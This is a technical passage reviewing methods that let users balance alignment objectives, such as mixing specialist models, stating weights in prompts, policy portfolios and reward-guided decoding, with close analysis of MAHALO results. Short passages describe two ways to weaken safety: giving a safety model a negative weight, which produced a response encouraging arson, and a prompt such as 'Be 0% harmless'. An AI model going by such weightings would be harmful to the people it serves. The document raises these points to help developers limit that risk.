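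| Weights (coding / safety / general) | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model only | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model only | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General model only | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

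The weights have a much larger effect here than in MAHALO, probably because the models had learned different skills separately. The combination beat the coding model on all four tests when that model had a weight of 0.75, but with equal weights it scored lower on coding than any single model. The coding model had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, so the derivation above doesn't strictly apply to it, although Shi and colleagues argue that their framework extends to such models. A mixture's score won't necessarily fall between those of its component models, so developers have to test the weightings that users will be able to choose.

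MOD has to run every specialist for every token, and all of them must use the same tokenizer. Unlike parameter merging, it can combine specialists with different sizes and architectures.

Giving a safety model a negative weight can also make the combined model harmful. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 2 and a harmlessness model a weight of −1. The combination had a harmlessness score of −11.96, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone. With weights of 5 and −4, the combination encouraged a user who asked how to burn down a house. A developer who lets users set the weights therefore has to limit the range allowed.

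### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow a balance stated in its prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context (2024) labels training responses with their scores on each objective and fine-tunes the model to produce responses that match the scores in the prompt. The developer needs to know the range of each reward and how to convert a user's preferences into target scores.

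MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, puts each objective's weight in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the program draws a set of weights, adds them to the prompt and scores the response by the sum of the rewards under those weights. PPO then updates the model.

How well the model follows different weightings depends on which ones it sees in training. When Lee and colleagues trained mostly on balanced weightings, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. With humour and helpfulness, the range collapsed under the same training, and training on more extreme weightings restored it. A developer can't easily know in advance which weightings will be hard to learn.

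MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution of training weightings $p$ as the model learns:

$$\max_\theta \min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average weighted reward when the prompt contains the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Training starts with all weightings equally likely. In each round, the program tests a sample of weightings, makes those with low rewards more likely and then updates the model on weightings from the new distribution. However, a low reward can also mean that an objective is simply hard to satisfy. The formula doesn't compare the reward with the best one attainable, so it may direct training to weightings where little improvement is possible.

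Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO achieved the best trade-offs on most of their tasks, which covered dialogue, safety and summarisation with up to three objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any competing method and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each weighting. None of these tasks has answers that a program can check, so the results don't show whether the method could balance engagement against mathematical correctness.

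A prompt is also easier for users to manipulate than a weight in the decoding program. If the model follows instructions like "Be 80% harmless", a user might add "Be 0% harmless" to the request. A developer who wanted to enforce a minimum level of safety would need training or controls that don't depend on the stated weights.

### A small portfolio of models

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, start from the observation that a model trained for one weighting is often nearly optimal for many others. A developer may therefore need only a small portfolio of models. They call a set of policies $P$ an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate portfolio if, for every weighting $\mathbf{w}$, some policy $\pi$ in the set satisfies

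$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}} - \delta,$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi)$ is the weighted reward minus any penalty for drift, and $\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is its highest possible value.

A small loss in the weighted score can come with a large difference in the accuracy and engagement a student gets. The imaginary tutors A, B and C from the beginning scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 on accuracy and 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85 on engagement. If these are the only possible models, B alone comes within 18% of the best weighted score under any weighting, and the better of A and C comes within 8%. But neither A nor C is balanced. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on engagement, a student offered only A and C would have to choose between them, though both score 0.70 and B scores 0.76.

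The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose, PALM, builds a portfolio in three stages:

1. Create a grid of weightings that is fine enough for every possible weighting to have a close neighbour.
2. Train a model for a grid point only if the existing models might not be good enough there. The program estimates this from upper bounds on the best attainable score.
3. Remove models that the portfolio doesn't need in order to cover the grid.

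The best weighted score is a convex function of the weights, so the straight line joining its values at two weightings gives one such upper bound for the weightings between them. Suppose the developer has trained only tutors A and C, which reach the best scores at the two extremes, 0.90 and 0.85. At equal weights, the best possible score is then at most 0.875. C scores 0.725 there, so it is at most 17% below the best. If the developer would accept a 20% loss, they don't need to train a model for equal weights.

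Kim and colleagues prove that, with $d$ objectives and tolerances $\mu$ and $\alpha$, the portfolio contains at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which guarantee a relative error of at most 20% plus an additive error, this allows about 557 models for two objectives and more than 230,000 for three. The guarantee by itself therefore doesn't promise a small portfolio. In practice, the second and third stages have to keep the number down, and the researchers report that the algorithm trains far fewer models than the grid contains.

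PALM was tested with full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small share of the parameters, and decoding methods such as MOD. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best weighted scores than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights.

A portfolio can also help users who can set the weights freely. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they want from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Such a user could instead compare sample responses from a few presets and choose the preset they like best.

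## Guiding generation with a reward model

The methods in the previous section all train a language model at least once on the objectives that users will later balance. Guided decoding instead keeps the language model's parameters fixed and uses a separate scorer to choose among continuations. To add an objective, a developer only needs to train another scorer, which can be much smaller than the language model.

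MAHALO's version works one step at a time. Shen and colleagues repeat this procedure until the response is complete:

1. Sample five candidates for the next step from the language model.
2. Score each candidate with a PRM, which also reads the prompt and the steps so far.
3. Add the candidate with the highest score to the response and discard the other four.
4. Keep the language model's internal state at the end of the chosen candidate, and sample the next five from there.

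The internal state is the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores to avoid processing earlier text again. In mathematics, a step ends at a blank line. For general questions, it ends at the end of a sentence or paragraph. In tutoring, a step is a whole message from the tutor.

Guiding generation requires a learned scorer even for accuracy in mathematics. A program can check answers during training, but a user's problem doesn't come with a reference answer to check against.

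### Adding the user's weights

Each guided run in the MAHALO study uses one scorer, so a user could choose an objective but not a balance between two. A weighted sum would allow a balance. If $P_m$ is the PRM for objective $m$ and $s_k$ is candidate $k$ for the next step, the program would choose

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_m w_m\,P_m(x, y_{1:t}, s_k),$$

where $y_{1:t}$ stands for the steps already written. The table shows five invented candidates. Its last three columns give the weighted sum when accuracy has a weight of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 and engagement has the rest.

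| Candidate | Accuracy | Engagement | Accuracy weight 0.8 | Accuracy weight 0.5 | Accuracy weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.71 | **0.65** | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.625 | **0.79** |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The winner changes with the weights only because both scores range from 0 to 1. In MAHALO, the value targets for accuracy range from 0 to 2, while the engagement PRM is a classifier that outputs probabilities from 0 to 1. If the accuracy scores in the table were twice as large, candidate 1 would also win at equal weights, with a weighted score of 1.05 against 1.025.

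Even with a shared range, engagement would rarely affect the choice if nearly all its scores fell between 0.90 and 0.95. Dividing each objective's scores by their usual spread would correct this, as it does for rewards in training.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a weighted sum of this kind, with one scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness together and another for length. Guidance by the first scorer alone made responses longer than the unguided model's. Giving length a negative weight shortened the responses, but they then won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers could move between these outcomes without retraining.

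### Why unfinished responses are hard to score

Many methods guide the choice of every token rather than every step, so their scorers have to rate text that stops mid-sentence. A reward model trained on finished responses is poorly suited to this because it is trained only to score preferred responses above rejected ones, which puts no constraint on the scores of fragments.

What the program needs to know is how good the response is likely to be once it is complete. This is the value of the fragment,

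$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) \mid y_{\le t}\,\big],$$

the average reward of the responses that the language model would go on to write from there.

Suppose a tutor has written "Your loop runs one time too many" and the next token is either a full stop or "because". The reward model gives the finished sentence 0.6 and the fragment ending in "because" 0.3, since the fragment resembles a cut-off response. But responses that continue from "because" go on to explain the error and score 0.8 on average, compared with 0.65 for those that continue after the full stop, so "because" has the higher value even though the reward model scores it lower.

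### Four ways to guide each token

Reward-guided search, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) introduced in *ARGS*, accepts this mismatch. For each of the $k$ most likely next tokens $v$, it adds the language model's own score to the reward model's score for the text so far plus that token:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w\,r([x_{<t}, v]).$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the language model's prediction. If the language model scores two tokens at −0.5 and −1.2 and their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, the first token has the higher combined score with $w = 1$ and the second with $w = 1.5$. The formula contains only one reward, so a developer with several objectives would have to combine them into a single reward first.

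In tests on general conversation with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over ordinary decoding. The same reward model guided and graded the responses, but GPT-4 also rated the guided response as better or equal in 64.3% of comparisons. Each token requires $k$ evaluations by the reward model, one for each candidate, but ten candidates worked about as well as 40.

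Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, trains a scorer to predict the value of a fragment. One version lets the language model finish many responses and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every point along the way. Another uses the fact that a fragment's value equals the average value after its next token, so it can learn from recorded text. The program then samples token $z$ with probability

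$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\big(\lambda V(x, y_{\le t}, z)\big).$$

If $\lambda = 2$ and two tokens are equally likely under the language model but have values of 0.9 and 0.4, the program chooses the first 73% of the time. To balance several objectives, it can replace $V$ with a weighted sum of values.

The program can also sample several blocks of text and keep the one with the highest value, much as MAHALO does with steps. For helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding blocks of up to 32 tokens brought a substantial improvement, while guiding single tokens brought little. Guiding blocks still didn't match best-of-$K$, which writes $K$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, probably because the value scorers were too imprecise. They picked the preferred response in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the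 reward model. When the goal was only to write longer responses, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward model itself as a language model. It gives every possible next token a probability $\pi_r$, and the reward for a response is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Training uses ordinary preference pairs, but the resulting model can score the next token directly. With a reward model $\pi_r^{(i)}$ for each objective, the rule is

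$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \Big(\pi_r^{(i)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{w_i/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helpfulness model 0.7 and 0.3, and the harmlessness model 0.2 and 0.8. The first token's probability is then 78% with exponents of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, 53% with 0.5 for each, and 27% with 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. As with MOD's blending of specialists, applying the product token by token only approximates applying it to whole responses.

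GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 65% of comparisons with ARGS, and ARGS's in 26%. GenARM was about even (48% to 45%) with a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. Xu and colleagues observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer, which fits the argument about fragments.

Writing ahead to avoid scoring fragments makes generation much slower. In their timings, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM and 7.7 with ARGS. It took 130.5 seconds with Transfer-Q, which tries ten candidates for each token and writes about 20 further tokens after each one before scoring.

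GenARM achieved a better range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups, and a range comparable to that from retraining with reinforcement learning for each balance. In these tests the exponent for harmlessness went up to 5 while the one for helpfulness never exceeded 1, so the exponents can't be read as percentages. The two reward models probably differed in how strongly they favoured one token over another, so a developer would have to calibrate them before offering users a slider for the balance.

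GenARM also has to run one reward model for every objective. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, add that reward models trained separately can conflict when a program combines them, so that responses don't match the balance the user asked for. PARM trains a single reward model on all the objectives and makes its parameters depend on the user's weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\mathbf{w})\,A.$$

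Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that training adds, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The small square matrix $W$ sits between $B$ and $A$. One part of $W$ is the same for all users and captures what the objectives have in common. A linear layer computes the other part from the weights.

Lin and colleagues report that, in tests on safety and general assistance, PARM followed the weights more closely than earlier methods and needed less compute to run. Adding an objective is harder with PARM than with GenARM, though, because the shared reward model has to be trained on it alongside the others.

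| Method | What the scorer rates | How the user's weights enter | Extra computation for $M$ objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | Five candidate steps | Not used in the experiments | Writing and scoring five versions of each step |
| ARGS | The text so far plus each of $k$ likely tokens | One weight on a single reward | $k$ reward-model evaluations per token |
| Controlled decoding | The expected final reward of a fragment | Weighted sum of values | $M$ value scorers, plus several versions of each block if used |
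| GenARM | Every possible next token | Exponents on the probabilities | $M$ reward models per token |
| PARM | Every possible next token | Input to the reward model | One reward model per token |

GenARM and PARM can both use a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 65-billion-parameter language model, which makes them attractive to developers who can run a large model but can't afford to train one. Neither paper tests how well its method balances a subjective goal against correct answers, and GenARM leaves mathematics and coding to future work.

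### When the weights or the scorers are missing

A system that serves many people may not know what balance each of them wants. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore optimises for the least favourable weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_m w_m V_m(\pi),$$

where $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of objective $m$ under the guided policy. The inner minimum puts all the weight on whichever objective is doing worst, so guidance concentrates on that one. Among the five candidates in the earlier table, this rule would choose candidate 2, whose lower score is 0.55. The price is that a user with a clear preference can't express it. As with any rule based on the lowest score, the scales also have to be comparable.

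Most of the newest papers keep the user's weights and try to improve or replace the scorers. Like PARM, *UniARM* (2026) uses one token-level reward model for all objectives. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate token-level reward model for each objective. Its framework comes from economics, where common agency means that several parties try to influence the same agent.

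*MATO* (2026) starts from the practical objection that all such methods need someone to train a reward model before a user can ask for a new quality. In its setting, users state objectives in ordinary language, such as "use concise language", and give each one a weight.

*REAR* (2026) derives a score for a preference by comparing the language model's behaviour with and without a description of that preference in the prompt. A developer can adjust the strength of the preference and use the resulting score to choose among complete responses or guide a search through partial ones. The method is convenient, but if the language model misinterprets the preference, the score will probably reflect the same error.

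### What guidance achieved in MAHALO

Shen and colleagues used the same five-candidate procedure in all three domains. In mathematics, they tried two accuracy scorers, a plain PRM and one trained on value targets. These targets combine the quality of a step with the chance that it leads to a correct answer. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Domain | Guidance | Accuracy | Engagement |
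|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 0.685 ± 0.016 | 0.513 ± 0.054 |
| | Accuracy, plain PRM | 0.763 ± 0.005 | 0.472 ± 0.007 |
| | Accuracy, value targets | 0.799 ± 0.017 | 0.455 ± 0.022 |
| | Engagement | 0.701 ± 0.035 | 0.719 ± 0.027 |
| Tutoring | None | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| | Accuracy | 0.713 ± 0.017 | 0.266 ± 0.017 |
| | Engagement | 0.651 ± 0.011 | 0.466 ± 0.011 |

The tutoring baseline comes from the main text. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.637 ± 0.035 for accuracy and 0.341 ± 0.012 for engagement.

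The gain in mathematical accuracy is large, and it is easy to trust because a program checked the final answers. The value targets added 3.6 percentage points over the plain PRM.

Guidance for engagement left accuracy slightly higher in both domains, but guidance for accuracy reduced engagement by 5.8 points in mathematics and by 7.2 points in tutoring, about a fifth of the original tutoring value. Shen and colleagues' claim that guidance leaves the other metrics close to their original levels therefore holds better for engagement guidance than for accuracy guidance.

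The loss in mathematics is less certain than the one in tutoring, because the unguided model's engagement varied considerably between runs. Raising the discount factor in the value targets from 0.9 to 0.95 also nearly eliminated the loss, with accuracy still at 0.799 and engagement at 0.505. An appendix table appears to show a better result, with accuracy of 0.763 and engagement of 0.719 on the same line, but those figures come from separate runs with different scorers, so no single model achieved both.

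Guidance can only choose among steps that the language model writes, so changing those steps may help as much. A prompt that asked for engaging explanations raised engagement to 0.701 without any scorer, almost as high as the 0.719 from guidance with the normal prompt. Combining the prompt with guidance raised engagement to 0.903, with accuracy at 0.700. The prompt is worth trying first because it requires no PRM or extra candidates.

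For human values, guidance toward any one value improved all three.

| Guidance | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

These gains are harder to interpret because trained reward models both guided the responses and graded them. Responses chosen for a high score from one reward model will tend to score highly on a similar one. The improvement in the other two values doesn't settle whether the responses got better, since all three reward models were trained on the same dataset and may share its biases. Guidance for honesty even gave a slightly higher truthfulness score than guidance for truthfulness did, so the three models may be measuring much the same thing.

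### Where to cut, and how to continue

The benefit of guidance depends on where the program stops to compare candidates. When it compared them at blank lines, mathematical accuracy was 79.9% and solutions averaged 7.2 steps. Comparing every 128 tokens gave 77.2% with an average of 4.9 steps. Comparing every 64 tokens gave 73.0%, despite more comparisons per solution (9.3 on average), and preserved only about two fifths of the gain over the unguided model.

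A fixed cut can fall in the middle of an equation, which is hard to score for the same reason that half a sentence is hard for a reward model to score. Mudgal and colleagues also found that shorter blocks generally gave worse results. For general questions, cutting at both sentences and paragraphs gave a helpfulness score of 0.671, versus 0.662 for sentences alone and 0.646 for paragraphs alone.

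MAHALO's cached state saves the language model from processing all the text again each time a chosen step is added, as it would in a simpler implementation. Reprocessing is slow, and it can also change the text's internal representation, for example because spaces at the join are split into tokens differently.

If a prompt has $|x|$ tokens and the response has $T$ tokens in $N$ steps, with $K$ candidates for each, Shen and colleagues estimate the cost as roughly

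$$K\,(|x|N + NT) \quad\text{with reprocessing, and}\quad |x| + KT \quad\text{with the cache.}$$

For a 100-token prompt, a 600-token solution, eight steps and five candidates, reprocessing takes 28,000 units of work and caching takes 3,100. The measured saving was smaller. On 50 mathematics problems, guided decoding took 165 seconds with reprocessing and 39 seconds with the cache. Random sampling with the cache took 9.7 seconds, so guided decoding still took about four times as long.

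Reprocessing also lowered quality on general questions. Even without a scorer, writing step by step with reprocessing reduced helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.469 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.186. With the cache, both stayed almost unchanged. When guided for helpfulness, the cached version scored 0.671 and the reprocessing version 0.614.

In mathematics, accuracy under guidance was nearly the same with the cache (79.9%) and with reprocessing (79.7%), perhaps because a blank line is a natural place to resume. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method of continuing makes no major difference in that domain. This conclusion fits their engagement results less well, because guidance reached 0.719 with the cache but only 0.635 with reprocessing.

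### How much a faulty scorer matters

Shen and colleagues also tried lower error rates in their test with random choices. The table shows what share of the gain over unguided generation remained at each rate, calculated from their scores for the plain accuracy PRM and the engagement PRM in mathematics.

| Share of random choices | Accuracy gain kept | Engagement gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 87% |
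| 25% | 66% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |

If every guided choice contributed equally, 90%, 75% and 50% of the gain would remain. The actual losses were mostly somewhat larger. The gain from guidance therefore shrinks gradually, but the results don't suggest that good choices make up for bad ones elsewhere in the solution.

### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

If a scorer consistently overrates certain mistakes, searching harder makes the problem worse. This is over-optimisation at decoding time.

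If one candidate in 100 contains a flaw that always earns the top score, such as an invented formula stated with great confidence, a program that picks the best of 5 candidates will choose a flawed one 5% of the time. This rises to 39% with 50 candidates and 99% with 500. The risk also accumulates when the program chooses step by step. With five candidates at each of about seven steps, it scores roughly 36 candidates per solution and has a 30% chance of choosing at least one flawed step, which later steps then build on.

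A rough measure of how hard a program searches is the KL divergence between guided and unguided responses. For the best of $K$ complete responses, it is at most

$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K},$$

and for step-by-step selection, at most that amount multiplied by the average number of steps. Five candidates over 7.2 steps give a limit of 5.8, while 16 candidates would give 13.2. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to values below 10, because earlier research had found significant signs of overfitting beyond that point.

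By the same formula, choosing among five versions of each sentence in a 20-sentence answer produces a divergence of at most 16.2. The true divergence may be much lower, and the threshold of 10 may not apply to other models. Still, this kind of guidance involves the most searching on general questions, where reward models trained only on complete responses provide the scores.

These studies don't show when more search becomes harmful. Shen and colleagues sampled five candidates in every domain. They did use GPT-4o to check the gains in engagement, and it rated 89.9% of guided mathematics solutions as engaging, compared with 81.1% of unguided ones. That gain of 8.7 points is much smaller than the 20.5 points from the original judge, but this doesn't necessarily mean that guidance exploited the original judge, because GPT-4o also rated more of the unguided solutions as engaging, which left less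 room for improvement. Guidance reduced the number of unengaging solutions by 46% according to GPT-4o's ratings and by 42% according to the original judge's.

Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose as they increased the weight on the reward model, then fell when the weight became too large. Coherence also declined. Since the reward model's own score for the finished response fell, this probably isn't over-optimisation in the usual sense, where the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the response as a whole.

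Changing the selection rule can limit the damage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that keeping the highest-scoring response can be suboptimal and proposes a more cautious algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares candidates in pairs instead of taking the highest score. It proves that corrupted rewards have a bounded effect on pairwise selection but an unbounded effect on choosing the top score. In its experiments, this approach reduced judge-rated toxicity by 47% compared with a deterministic method.

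Pairwise selection helps by limiting the effect of an inflated score. In a simple version, a program compares five candidates in all ten possible pairs, then picks one at random with probability proportional to its expected number of wins. A candidate with a hugely inflated score can win only its own four comparisons, so the program picks it at most 40% of the time. The same limit applies to a candidate that really is far better than the others, so a developer with a highly reliable scorer would do better to keep the top candidate every time.

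## Training or decoding: where each kind of objective gains most

A developer who wants a more accurate or more engaging model can train it for that quality, guide its decoding, or do both. Shen and colleagues propose that objectives with precise, checkable rewards gain most from search during decoding, while noisier, subjective objectives gain most from multi-objective training, with guided decoding as a refinement.

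As a first test, the table shows their own results as percentage-point gains over the untrained model. The training column uses the equal mixture of output heads, and the guidance column uses the best scorer trained for the objective in that row.

| Objective | Training | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 1.4 | **11.4** |
| Mathematics, engagement | **37.3** | 20.5 |
| Helpfulness | 5.9 | **9.6** |
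| Honesty | 6.5 | **16.6** |
| Truthfulness | 5.9 | **13.9** |
| Tutoring, accuracy | 3.3 | **7.3** |
| Tutoring, engagement | 12.9 | 12.8 |

The rule fits both rows for mathematics but not human values, where guidance produced larger gains on all three objectives even though no program can check any of them. In tutoring, engagement gained about 13 points with either method. Only one case supports the first half of the rule, because accuracy in mathematics is the only objective here that a program checks.

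The two columns have slightly different baselines. The untrained model solved 71.1% of the mathematics problems when it wrote each solution in one pass and 68.5% when it wrote step by step. The step-by-step score is the baseline for guidance. Most users would otherwise get the one-pass version, and guidance beat its score by 8.9 points.

### Why guidance did so well in mathematics

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because guidance relies on a learned scorer, here built on an existing PRM for mathematics. Guidance could therefore draw on knowledge that the training runs never used. Those runs trained for accuracy on 5,574 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, all written by the starting model.

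The small gain from training may also reflect the method. Shen and colleagues fixed their pairs before training began. Lanchantin and colleagues kept collecting new pairs with online DPO and raised a different model's score on MATH500 by 11 points. Their model started much lower, at 47.4%, but the success of guidance shows that the model in the MAHALO study also had room to improve. The gap between the 1.4-point gain from training and the 11.4-point gain from guidance is therefore partly due to the light form of training and the strong scorer used for guidance.

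*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model and reaches a conclusion close to the rule. It finds that extra computation at inference helps more than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. On this account, the benefit of inference depends on how good a scorer the developer has when the model is in use. Checkable answers make a good scorer easier to train and test, but they don't guarantee one.

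Many programming problems come with example inputs and outputs, so a real check is sometimes available at that point. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports that using these public examples to select among candidate programs raised correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and cut costs. However, keeping any available candidate when the model that judged the candidates failed would have recovered 61 submissions, so most of the improvement seems to come from avoiding the judge's failures.

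### Training and guidance combined

Shen and colleagues also guided the model they had trained. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 0.725 | 0.873 |
| Accuracy guidance only | 0.799 | 0.455 |
| Training and accuracy guidance | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| Engagement guidance only, normal prompt | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Training and engagement guidance, normal prompt | 0.711 | 0.681 |
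| Engagement guidance only, engaging prompt | 0.700 | 0.903 |
| Training and engagement guidance, engaging prompt | 0.721 | 0.906 |

Combining training with accuracy-guided decoding gave the best overall result, with 0.800 for accuracy and 0.855 for engagement. It is also the best evidence for the rule, because the two accuracy-guided runs use the same decoding procedure and differ only in training. Training added 40 points to engagement and almost nothing to accuracy.

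With engagement guidance, the combination reached 0.906 only when the prompt asked for intuitive explanations and relatable examples. With the normal prompt it scored 0.681, well below the 0.873 the trained model scored without guidance. The study's main table lists only the higher figure and omits the special prompt. The appendix gives the prompt for the runs with engagement guidance but not for the trained model alone, so a difference in prompts might explain part of the drop.

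With the same prompt and guided decoding, the trained model scored only 0.3 points higher than the untrained model on engagement and 2.1 points higher on accuracy. A developer who can write a suitable prompt and has the resources to run guided decoding may therefore gain little engagement from training.

For human values, the trained model improved under every kind of guidance.

| Guidance for the trained model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
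|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |
| Helpfulness | **0.717** | 0.455 | 0.389 |
| Honesty | 0.697 | **0.520** | **0.411** |
| Truthfulness | 0.683 | 0.487 | 0.363 |

The gains from the two methods are nearly additive. Together they raised helpfulness by about 14 points and honesty by about 22, while the separate gains sum to 15 and 23. But guidance for truthfulness raised truthfulness less than guidance for either of the other two objectives did. The gap of almost 5 points between honesty and truthfulness guidance is far larger than the variation between runs. One possible reason is that a false claim may become apparent only after several sentences, while an admission of uncertainty is easy to recognise in a fragment.

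The tutoring results depend on which part of the paper one reads.

| Guidance for the trained tutor | Accuracy, main table | Accuracy, appendix | Engagement, main table | Engagement, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.380 | 0.385 |
| Engagement | 0.712 | 0.651 | 0.542 | 0.515 |

Without guidance, the trained tutor scored 0.689 for accuracy and 0.451 for engagement. The main table shows that both kinds of guidance made it more accurate, but the appendix shows that both made it less accurate, and Shen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Engagement guidance increased engagement in both versions, so that finding is safer.

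### When the same model guides and grades

Shen and colleagues probably used the same reward models to guide the responses on human values and to grade them. They don't say so, but they describe training only one set and name no separate scorer.

Using the same reward model to select responses and grade them will overstate the gain from selection. Suppose the real quality of five candidates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, the winning candidate will score 1.64 above the mean, but its real quality will be only 0.82 above it, because selection also favours candidates whose errors raise their scores. A second grader whose errors are independent of the first's would measure a gain of 0.82 on average.

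*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows this problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Best-of-$N$ sampling generates $N$ complete responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As $N$ grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

The choice of grader can also bias a comparison between training and selection. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single images from an image generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from the untrained generator, as chosen by a vision-language model. According to human ratings, the trained generator's images were correct 5.5 percentage points more often than the chosen images. This gap disappeared when the judge was the same kind of model as the one that chose the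 images, and it almost doubled when the judge was the same kind as the training reward.

Guidance for human values probably had a similar advantage in the MAHALO study. Training benefits somewhat too, since its preference pairs and the reward models came from the same dataset. But guidance directly selects for whatever the reward models score highly, including outputs they overrate. Its larger gains are therefore weak evidence against the rule, and a fair test would need a separate grader.

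The tutoring scores have a related weakness, because PRMs selected the training pairs, guided the responses and graded the results. According to one appendix, the researchers trained these PRMs from a Llama model, but according to another, the PRMs used for evaluation came from a Qwen model. The grader may therefore have been separate, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a cleaner design. For most of its datasets, the researchers used 10% of the preference data both to run DPO and to train a reward model that selects responses. They trained a second reward model on the full training data and used it only for grading. Training and selection thus use the same data, and different reward models select and grade the responses. The two reward models could still share some errors because their data overlaps.

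### What GPT-4o and human raters found

Mathematical engagement is the only objective that training clearly improved more than guidance did. The LLM judge that scored engagement had also labelled the training data, so Shen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o and, for the trained model, with three human annotators. The table shows the percentage of solutions each rater considered engaging.

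| Rater | Before and after training | Without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, 500 problems | 50.1 → 87.3 | 51.3 → 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, 500 problems | 84.2 → 96.8 | 81.1 → 89.9 |
| Human majority, 100 problems | 64 → 87 | – |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the results went in the same direction as with the original judge, but the gain from training, 12.6 points, was only about a third as large. Shen and colleagues nevertheless write that the two judges' results match in both direction and scale.

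The two judges agree more closely on the share of unengaging solutions eliminated. Training eliminated 80% of them according to GPT-4o and 75% according to the original judge, whereas guidance with the normal prompt eliminated less than half according to either.

Each of the three human annotators also preferred the trained model, by 29, 29 and 14 points. Their majority vote matched the original judge on 77% of solutions. Because both called most solutions engaging, they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

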